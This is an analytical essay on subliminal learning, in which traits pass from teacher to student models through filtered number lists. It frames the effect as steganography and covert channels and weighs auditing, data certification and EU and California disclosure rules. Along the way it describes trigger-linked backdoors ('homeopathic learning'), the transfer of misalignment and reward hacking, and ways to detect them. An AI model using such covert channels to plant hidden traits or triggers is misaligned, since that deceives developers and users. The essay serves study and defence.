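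The student doesn't apply a decoding rule either, since training never compares one prompt with another. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students imitate their teachers "on the level of individual activations", not at a broader semantic level. This is closer to copying than to deciphering, because the student doesn't have to work out which trait shaped the data. Students would also be poor decoders, since Zhao and Zhong found that some other answer usually gained more than the teacher's trait did.

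It is also unclear what the message would be. Blank and colleagues could nearly stop transfer by removing a single direction from the teacher's activations, or produce it by adding one, so what reaches the student seems closer to a direction than to the word "owl". Morgulis and Hewitt call the stated preference "only a byproduct" of the vector they added to the teacher. A code needs a definite set of messages, but here the set could be 17 animals, all possible prompts or all possible directions, depending on what the experimenter looks for.

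### Prisoners and a warden

Encryption hides the content of a message, while steganography hides its existence. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford's *Provably Secure Steganography* traces the scientific study of steganography to a problem that Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983 and published in 1984. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but a warden reads everything they send each other and will put them in solitary confinement if he finds a coded message. Their letters must therefore look innocent and still convey the plan.

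Simmons called such a hidden route a subliminal channel. In his version, the prisoners add extra digits to each message so they can tell whether the warden has forged it. The warden expects these digits, and some of them can carry a second message. The term "subliminal learning" shares the word, but Simmons's prisoners set up their channel on purpose.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. Let $P_C$ be the distribution of innocent messages (covertext) and $P_S$ the distribution of messages with something hidden in them (stegotext). Alice's system is $\varepsilon$-secure if

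$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_C \,\|\, P_S) \leq \varepsilon.$$

If the divergence is zero, the warden can only guess. Otherwise $\varepsilon$ limits how well he can do. With $\varepsilon$ in bits, a warden who never accuses innocent prisoners misses a hidden message with a probability of at least $2^{-\varepsilon}$, so at one bit he misses at least half of them. Over $n$ independent messages, his chance of missing the pattern can shrink roughly as $2^{-n\varepsilon}$, so with enough messages he can detect even a small divergence.

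Cachin's warden has unlimited computing power. Hopper and colleagues instead consider wardens with limited time. Their system is a pair of algorithms that share a random key. The first takes the key, a hidden message and the history of the conversation, and produces innocent-looking documents. The second uses the key and the history to recover the hidden message, with a negligible chance of error. A warden $W$ receives either these documents or ordinary ones and guesses which they are. His advantage is

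$$\left|\Pr[W \text{ says "hidden"} \mid \text{stegotext}] - \Pr[W \text{ says "hidden"} \mid \text{covertext}]\right|.$$

The system is secure if this difference is very small for every warden within the limits. The warden lacks only the key, and may know both algorithms and even choose the hidden message.

### Comparing two readers

Both definitions compare suspect messages with innocent ones, but often nobody knows what a language model's innocent text would look like. Anwar and colleagues therefore compare two readers. The Receiver knows how to decode the signal, and the Sentinel has similar abilities but doesn't. An auditor sets both of them a task with a correct answer $Y$, such as naming the teacher's favourite animal. Let $X$ be the information they have anyway, $Z$ the suspect signal, and $U$ the best average score that readers of a given kind can reach. The signal's usable information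 for the Receiver, measured here in scores instead of losses, is

$$I_{\text{rec}} = U_{\text{rec}}(Y \mid X, Z) - U_{\text{rec}}(Y \mid X).$$

With $I_{\text{sen}}$ defined in the same way for the Sentinel, the steganographic gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{steg}} = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}.$$

Dividing the gap by $I_{\text{rec}}$ gives the fraction of the Receiver's benefit that the Sentinel cannot get. Anwar and colleagues count a signal as steganographic if the gap is positive. A code that any capable model can read has no positive gap, so by this definition encoding alone isn't steganography.

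They state that the measure applies only if the auditor can intercept the signal, show it to both readers, test their responses without causing real harm, and see the effects before the test ends. The result also depends on the task, so an auditor who asked only about politicians could miss a preference for owls.

These readers observe a signal and then respond. Students train on the signal, which changes the reader, so applying the gap to them extends the definition. This difference matters for number lists. Models that only had the lists in their context couldn't identify the teacher's preference, so comparing two such models would reveal no gap.

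Suppose instead that we count whatever a student answers after training as its response. In an invented example, the teachers' favourites are spread evenly over 17 animals. Qwen students name the right one 70% of the time and Llama students 8%, while guessing would give about 6%. The numbers then improve Qwen's score by 64 percentage points and Llama's by 2, so the gap is 62 points, or 97% of Qwen's benefit. (The variety of animals is essential. If every teacher loved cats, a student could get full marks by always answering "cat", and the numbers would add nothing.)

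The definition also uses the best score each kind of reader can reach. For students, that means the best result of any training method, so if a different learning rate would have raised Llama's score, the measured gap is larger than the true one.

Anwar and colleagues point out that even an accurate gap cannot distinguish information that someone deliberately hid from information that the Sentinel is too weak to use. They suggest trying more capable Sentinels, since a gap that persists is stronger evidence of steganography. That check would mislead an auditor of owl numbers. A more capable model with different weights is still the wrong model to pick up the trait, so the gap would probably persist even though nobody had hidden anything.

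### Owl numbers in the warden's hands

| Part of the problem | Prisoners | Owl experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden message | An escape plan | A preference, which the prompt tells the teacher to express in its answers |
| Innocent cover | Everyday letters | Number lists that pass a format filter |
| Shared key | A secret that both prisoners hold | The weights of the base model |
| Intent | Both prisoners want to deceive the warden | The researchers want to see whether the preference passes on |
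| Unaware warden | Reads the letters and sees only small talk | Filters and judges that find no mention of owls |

The number lists are a weaker cover than they look. Cachin observes that encryption with a one-time pad, which turns a message into random-looking bits, would be perfectly secure steganography if the prisoners' innocent messages were random bits too. But, he adds, "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption!" A sensible warden would be just as suspicious of long lists of arbitrary numbers, which pass as innocent in the experiment only because the researchers asked for them.

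The researchers also act for both sides, writing the owl prompt and the filter meant to catch references to owls. Someone who published the file to influence other people's models would come closer to Simmons's problem, because the developers who downloaded it wouldn't know about the preference. Even then, the student wouldn't correspond to Bob, who is a partner and wants the message, because the student and its developer are the targets.

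Intent and a key can also occur separately. When researchers use logit-linear selection to build a preference dataset, they choose the entries for a hidden effect. Anwar and colleagues describe a similar practice called coverless steganography, in which the sender picks unaltered items whose natural features already convey the message. But data chosen by logit-linear selection influence several unrelated models, so there is little sign of a key. An owl teacher's numbers depend on something like a key, but nobody picked them for their effect.

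Long and Paulo's masked random numbers have both features, because the researchers chose which numbers to train on for their effect on one particular model. This experiment is the closest so far to steganography, although the student model still isn't a recipient cooperating with the sender.

### Weights as a key

Shared weights resemble a key in that the same file strongly affects models that have them but has little effect on most others. Hadley and Gultepe made a new matching pair by adding the same random noise to both models.

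The comparison fails in other ways. Alice and Bob choose a key to keep their message from the warden, while engineers train a base model to be useful and then make teachers and students from it for convenience. A good key also works completely or not at all, but a partial match between weights can allow some transfer. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia tests, a teacher and student that shared only a random start showed more transfer than an unmatched pair, but much less than a pair made from the same finished model.

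In Hopper and colleagues' system, the key is also separate from the algorithms, so Alice and Bob can replace it without changing anything else. A model's weights, however, are most of the algorithm. They determine how the owl prompt changes the numbers and how the student responds to those numbers, so replacing the weights means using a different model.

A fair warden may know everything except the key, so whether we call the weights a key or part of the algorithm determines whether the warden may have them. Anyone can download Qwen's weights, so a warden should have them, and then no secret key protects the owl numbers. GPT-4.1's weights are private. Cloud's team could train students through OpenAI's service without having the weights, so even the people running the channel couldn't inspect the supposed key.

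### Evidence in a single reply

Hu and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate of how quickly an auditor who has the base model and the right prompt to test could detect the preference. Across their four Qwen datasets, the average loss was 0.410 with the teacher's prompt and 0.523 with no prompt.

The size of these losses indicates that they are averages per token. If 0.410 were the loss on a whole reply, the teacher would typically have given each reply a probability of about $e^{-0.410}$, or 66%, which is implausible for a list of up to ten varied numbers.

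The difference is 0.113 nats per token, where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms (about 1.44 bits). On average, each token therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the teacher's prompt by $e^{0.113}$, or about 1.12. The number of tokens needed for evidence of 100 to 1 is

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{0.523 - 0.410} = \frac{4.605}{0.113} \approx 41.$$

Qwen writes numbers one digit at a time, so this is roughly the length of one reply of ten three-digit numbers. For comparison, in Hu's dataset of 6s and 7s the teacher's prompt cut the loss from 1.252 to 0.138, and the same calculation gives about four tokens. Per token, the owl-type datasets provide about a tenth as much evidence as Hu's blatant pattern.

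The estimate is an average, and a single reply can point the other way, as Liu and colleagues found. It also overstates how much of the evidence concerns the animal. Compared with using no prompt, GBDA's gibberish prompts reduced the loss by 63% as much as the real prompt did.

Telling an owl teacher from a cat teacher is harder. LARGO's best-fitting prompt for the owl data praised cats. Because it fit best, its loss must be no higher than the average of LARGO's five owl runs, 0.457. The real owl prompt had a loss of 0.413. The owl prompt's advantage over this cat prompt is therefore at most 0.044 nats per token, so getting 100-to-1 evidence for the owl prompt takes at least 105 tokens, or two to three replies. A cat prompt that differed from the owl prompt only in the animal might fit even better and be harder to rule out.

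The odds themselves need some caution, because of how the teacher sampled its numbers. If a model without the prompt had written the numbers by ordinary sampling at temperature 1, the chance of finding evidence of 100 to 1 for a given wrong prompt would be at most 1%. Hu's team didn't sample this way, so that guarantee doesn't hold, and 0.113 is not exactly a KL divergence. Before accusing anyone, an auditor should score a neutral model's lists, drawn with the same sampler, in the same way. (Those lists would also come closer to measuring Cachin's $\varepsilon$, which averages over innocent messages and not over suspect ones.)

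The auditor can test many candidate prompts instead of guessing the right one in advance. Testing a million candidates raises the required odds by a factor of a million, which takes only about 122 more tokens at the same rate. But the right prompt must be among the candidates. The teachers' real prompts were about 30 tokens long, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{150}$ strings of that length, so the auditor still needs a search method such as SALVE.

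### The same file without the model

An auditor without Qwen can't calculate either loss, because both come from Qwen's probabilities for each token. The auditor can still count digits, look for repeated numbers or train a classifier. These methods are at a disadvantage because, by a standard result Cachin cites, processing a message can't increase the divergence between the innocent and suspicious distributions. A digit count discards the request, the order of the numbers and what Qwen would have predicted at each position, so it may lose most of the evidence. The probe that van der Weijden and colleagues trained on single sequences barely beat guessing.

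An auditor who has the model also needs a prompt to test. The auditor can calculate the loss without one, but a loss of 0.523 isn't suspicious by itself, since the loss varied between Hu's datasets from 0.492 for dogs to 0.542 for cats. The evidence appears only when the auditor tries a prompt and finds that the model predicts the numbers better with it than without it. Until then, the owl teacher's choices look like the ordinary randomness of a model asked for arbitrary numbers.

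The owl numbers differ measurably from a neutral model's, and an auditor with the right tools could establish this from a few replies. They look innocent because most people who inspect them lack those tools. They therefore don't meet Cachin's standard of perfect security, which requires them to be statistically indistinguishable from innocent text.

### Better names for the signal

Hopper and colleagues roughly define a covert channel as any means of exchanging information in violation of a security policy. By that definition, the owl numbers form a covert channel only if somebody has forbidden the teacher to pass on its preferences. The term comes from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which is about how to stop a program from passing on information about the customer who uses it. Lampson reserved "covert" for channels not intended to transfer information at all. He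 classed a program's bill as a legitimate channel, even though the charges could reveal something about the customer. The number lists are more like the bill, because they are the output the researchers requested.

"Side channel" has a similar problem. In cryptography it usually means an unintended leak through how a device operates, such as its timing or power use, whereas the owl preference comes through the numbers themselves.

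"Leakage" rightly suggests that a preference can be passed on without anyone intending it. But a leak usually involves something that was supposed to stay inside, and the owl prompt was never confidential. The word also wrongly suggests that any model trained on the data would pick up the preference.

"Fingerprint" captures the dependence on a particular model. Fingerprints are usually left by accident, but in information hiding the word means a deliberate mark. Cachin describes sellers who embed a different marker in every copy of a file so they can identify the buyer who leaked it. In that field, calling the owl numbers a fingerprint would imply that somebody had marked them.

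"Trace" fits the file best. A trace may or may not be meant as a message, and it can be obvious to someone with the right knowledge and invisible to everyone else. But the word describes only the teacher's effect on the numbers. It leaves out that training on the owl numbers can make a student answer like its teacher.

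## What each view implies for inspecting and governing training data

Companies buy, share and publish training data written by language models, so somebody has to decide whether a file is safe to train on. The three views lead to different advice about who should decide and how.

If the trait is in the data, an inspector can examine a file once and certify it for every buyer, as a laboratory can test paint for lead without knowing who will use it. This policy would sometimes be too strict, because a file could fail inspection and still be harmless to many buyers. Hu's team, for example, recovered animal preferences from number lists that had hardly changed the Llama students trained on them.

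If the trait is in the model that trains on the data, inspecting the file is largely pointless, and the buyer has to train a model on it and test that model instead. The buyer then finds a problem only after paying for the training, and the test doesn't show which of perhaps hundreds of files caused it.

If the trait belongs to the pairing of data and model, a certificate must name the model and the training recipe it covers. It might state that fine-tuning a certain version of Qwen on this file, with LoRA at rank 8 and a given learning rate, raised none of 40 listed traits above a control. The recipe matters because the same lists can change one Qwen student a great deal and another hardly at all.

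The certificate should also name the exact file. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the numbers affected transfer much more than the seeds used in training. A supplier's next batch could therefore behave differently even with the same teacher and settings.

Training data need both inspection and labeling, much as blood banks screen donations for viruses that could harm any recipient and label them by blood type, which matters only in relation to the person who receives the blood. Text that openly praises owls can influence almost any model, so one inspection can serve every buyer. Numbers generated by a teacher model that likes owls also need a label naming the teacher's base model, because their effect depends on which model is trained on them.

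### Clean data that make a trait appear

Even a certificate that names the model and recipe can omit an important factor, the other data in the same training run. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that examples with little effect alone can instil a trait once a developer adds clean, contrasting examples. Their study, *Homeopathic Learning*, involved researchers at Anthropic, Truthful AI and other institutions, and its title refers to the homeopathic belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

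In one experiment, a teacher model with instructions to answer in German wrote 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A Qwen3-8B student trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the base model had written for other users, without the German instruction. The resulting student answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the original lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, so the longer training wasn't the cause.

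The name Michael acted as a trigger, a feature that appeared in the German teacher's examples but not in the clean ones. When the team removed all the names, the effect disappeared.

The same thing happened without a teacher model. Students trained on archaic bird names rarely answered like someone from the 19th century until the team added modern bird names. In another test, the team trained students on examples of cheating at a task, under a system prompt that asked them to cheat. Adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed close to that of the untrained model.

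Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Let $u$ be how strongly the student links the trait to the task of continuing number lists, and $v$ how strongly it links the trait to the trigger. In the German teacher's examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so any values with $u + v = 1$ fit perfectly. Which values the student learns depends on regularization, a penalty on large changes to the model. Linking German to the task requires a smaller change than linking it to the trigger, a name, because the task takes up much more of each example. The student therefore links German mainly to the task, and nobody notices because ordinary questions don't involve continuing number lists.

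Clean examples contain the same task without the trait, so they push $u$ down, and $v$ has to rise to fit the German teacher's examples. With $n_p$ of those examples and $n_c$ clean ones, we can write the quantity that training minimizes as

$$n_p(u + v - 1)^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,u^2 + c\,v^2.$$

Here $a$ and $c$ are the penalties on the two links, with $a$ much smaller than $c$, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the original one, from 0 to 1. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the researchers' formula for the share of the trait that appears when a question contains only the trigger:

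$$v = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

With their illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and 5,000 examples from the German teacher, the share is 3% without clean data. It rises to 37% with 1,000 perfectly matched clean examples and 76% with 100,000. If the clean data are unrelated to the task, $q$ is zero and the share stays at 3%.

The formula doesn't cover everything the team saw. A Gemma student trained on about 50,000 of the German teacher's lists learned to answer Michael in German without any clean data, which shouldn't happen under the formula. Clean data can also weaken a trait. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work by Schrodi's team, in which generating a quarter of the data with an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated subliminal learning. The language-model experiments used only two small models, fine-tuned on data built to carry a trait.

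Still, an inspector who trained a test student on the German teacher's file alone would have passed the file. This is compatible with the data view because the clean lists came from a model with no instruction to use German, so they can't have supplied that preference. They supplied the contrast that tied the preference to Michael. But a certificate based on a test student has to cover the final mixture of data, which usually only the buyer knows.

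The same problem could arise by accident. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialized models, such as one for coding and one for medicine. Clarke and colleagues suggest that if the medical model had an unwanted trait, medical subject matter could act as the trigger, and the student might show the trait only when answering medical questions.

### One supplier and two developers

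Suppose a supplier fine-tunes a base model and uses it to generate a million fake bank transactions for training fraud-detection models. Without the supplier noticing, the fine-tuning has also made its model too willing to agree with users. A filter confirms that the file contains only dates, amounts and account numbers. Developers A and B both buy the file, but A uses it to train a model built from the same base model, while B uses it to train one from an unrelated family.

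A is at much greater risk than B because A's model is closely related to the supplier's, but B still faces some risk. If the file contained customer-service conversations instead, B would need to be nearly as careful as A, since traits can pass more easily between model families through ordinary language.

The supplier should tell both developers which base model it used, how it changed that model, how it sampled the data and what it filtered out. It should also disclose what it knows about the model's ancestry, because models with different names can share an ancestor, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o probably do.

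The supplier should also provide a control file containing the unmodified base model's answers to the same requests. Without it, A couldn't easily tell the effect of the supplier's fine-tuning from the effect of training on any list of transactions. A could make this file itself if the base model were public and the supplier shared its requests. If the base model is private, only its owner or someone else with access can make the file.

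Testing should start with the supplier's model, because asking it ordinary questions takes little effort and might reveal the excessive agreement before anyone trains on its data. This wouldn't catch every problem, since students sometimes gain a related trait more strongly than the one their teacher has. A should then train two versions of its model with its real recipe and full mixture of data, one with the supplier's file and one with the control file, and compare how readily they agree with false statements. B could reasonably run its usual tests and make the full comparison only if they found something unusual.

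If A's model flatters its users, Lewontin's argument rules out attributing 60% of the problem to the supplier's file and 40% to A's choice of model. Responsibility can still depend on what each company knew and could have done.

If the supplier misnamed its base model or hid a known fault, it should answer for A's losses. If it disclosed everything and A skipped the comparison, the fault is mainly A's. A supplier that never tested its own model should bear some of the cost, because nobody else was in as good a position to do so. And if both took reasonable care, A should still answer to its own users, since A chose to release the model and can withdraw it. The contract could settle whether A may recover any of its costs from the supplier. (This is a proposal about what would be fair, not a description of liability law.)

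### What current rules record

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, and Article 10 sets data-governance rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publicly describe the data used to train generative AI systems.

| Rule | What it requires about synthetic data | Status in early December 2026 |
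|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | The name of the generating model if it is on the market, and otherwise general information | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Article 10 | Attention to where data came from, with no explicit duty to name a generating model | Applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| California AB 2013 | Whether the developer used synthetic data | In force, with an appeal pending |

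The EU summary comes closest to recording what A needs. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a provider to name models on the market that generated synthetic data for it and, if its own model is a modified version of another, to name that model too. Together, these two entries could show that a teacher and student share a base model.

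But in the case above, the result depends on how A obtained the file. If the supplier made it on A's behalf, it counts as synthetic data, and A has to name the generating model if that model is on the market. If A bought an existing private file, it appears to count as data from third parties, which needs only a general description unless the dataset is publicly known. If A licensed the data from a rightsholder, it only has to report the type of content, such as text or images. Two companies could therefore train on the same million transactions, and only one might have to name the model that generated them.

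A might not have to publish a summary, because a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must do so only if the change is substantial enough to make the company the provider of the new model. The template also doesn't require the exact mixture of sources, and that mixture matters for homeopathic learning. The Commission designed the template mainly to help people enforce rights such as copyright and data protection, while protecting trade secrets.

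OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows the template, names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data and states that GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model. OpenAI also used unnamed "specialized internal and third-party models". An outsider can't tell whether any of these came from the same base model as GPT-6 Astra, the case that would matter most for subliminal learning.

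Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the European Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrections. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries in January. The AI Accountability Lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80, along with 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

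Article 10 won't help A soon. It covers A's model only if the model is part of a high-risk system, and for the uses in Annex III it now starts to apply in December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm Cooley says the delay comes from an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026.

AB 2013 covers more companies but requires less detail. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that it applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California, and that fine-tuning can count as substantial modification. Both A and B could be covered. Under California's *Civil Code section 3111*, where the law now appears, the only thing they would have to disclose about synthetic data is whether they used it. They would also have to give the sources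 or owners of their datasets, which might identify the supplier but not its model.

The only disclosure about synthetic data in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had identified specific datasets in its California disclosure. Elon Musk's company xAI argues that the law requiring these disclosures violates the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal over a temporary block of the law on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November.

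### What the safeguards can establish

A filter can establish that a file contains no forbidden words and keeps to a certain format, but not that the file won't pass on a trait. In Scientific American, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the original team had missed some meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers couldn't identify the associated trait better than chance. If so, using that model to screen the numbers wouldn't work much better than filtering by words and format.

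An auditor can use provenance records to check whether a teacher and student share a base model, and to choose which model to use in the audit. The records can't show that the teacher had a bad trait, and a supplier can falsify them. If someone later discovers a fault in a teacher, developers can use the records to find out which of their models trained on its outputs.

Developers should keep these records separate from the training text. A tag or template that appears only in one teacher's outputs could become a trigger, so Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing such features before mixing data from different sources. They haven't tested whether this works.

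Auditing a dataset with a model can reveal a trait before anyone trains on the data. Hu and colleagues present SALVE, their search for the prompt behind a dataset, as one such tool. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* proposes using gradients, which have so far worked only for steered teachers. A clear result from either method is evidence about how the teacher was steered or prompted, though a given student may still not pick up the trait. Finding nothing is much less informative, because the auditor may have used the wrong model or guessed wrong about how the teacher got its trait.

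It makes sense to audit each supplier's file before mixing it with others. Dilution made preferences harder to recover in Hu's experiments, but in homeopathic learning it can make the trait appear. An audit of the mixture might therefore fail when the danger is greatest.

Tests after training measure the model that people will use, but only in the situations the testers try. A tester who never mentioned Michael would have found no German. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* warns that standard evaluations often miss rare behaviours that training caused. Its method exaggerates the differences between a model before and after training, so that these behaviours appear more often.

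Testers should also use the system prompts from training, since a preference can vanish under a different prompt. They should test the version of the model that users will get. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) reports that quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, changes a subliminally learned preference. Results from testing the original model may therefore not hold for the compressed one.

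Some safeguards try to block the trait instead of detecting it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes inoculation prompting, which adds a prompt that calls for the trait to the training examples. This is meant to make the student show the trait only under that prompt. The developer has to know the trait in advance, and the prompt can itself become a trigger, as it did in Clarke and colleagues' experiment with cheating examples. Another method, consensus decoding, suppresses a trait when only a minority of several datasets for the same task carry it, but it doesn't stop a model from learning the trait.

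### The case against new duties

A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still oppose new rules. The traits are mostly favourite animals and similar preferences, which the original team called simplistic, according to Nature Asia. Many students barely change, and the effect can disappear with a different learning rate or system prompt. Researchers usually prompted or trained the teachers to show an unusually strong trait, then trained the students on little besides the teachers' output. The 15.7% rate of misaligned answers in *Homeopathic Learning* is the average of each training run's highest rate, so it overstates what a developer would typically see.

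Thorough testing would also be expensive. Suppose a developer tests each of 200 files against a control, with three training runs for the file and three for the control. That takes 1,200 runs. Homeopathic learning suggests testing the files in combination too, and 200 files make 19,900 pairs. No developer could do this for every model, and a law that required it would favour the largest companies.

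Disclosure also has drawbacks. In the California case, xAI argues that even a partial account of its data sources could help rivals. Many EU summaries are of poor quality, which suggests that developers might fill in another compulsory entry vaguely too. The AI Accountability Lab gave the summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

These are good reasons not to require a certificate for every dataset, but weaker reasons to ignore the problem. A trait that appears only under certain prompts is harder to find in testing and may still matter to the users who trigger it. Some of the traits are also not trivial. Filtered numbers have passed on misalignment, and according to Clarke and colleagues, *Beyond Owls* found that subliminal learning can also pass on backdoors and a tendency to hack in tasks where the model acts as an agent.

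The least burdensome useful rule would require suppliers to tell customers which model wrote the data and which base model that model came from. Most suppliers already know this and could disclose it in confidence. Developers could then reserve the most demanding comparisons for cases where their base model matches the supplier's or the supplier's model has a known fault. They could test the final mixture once and examine individual files only if that test revealed a problem.
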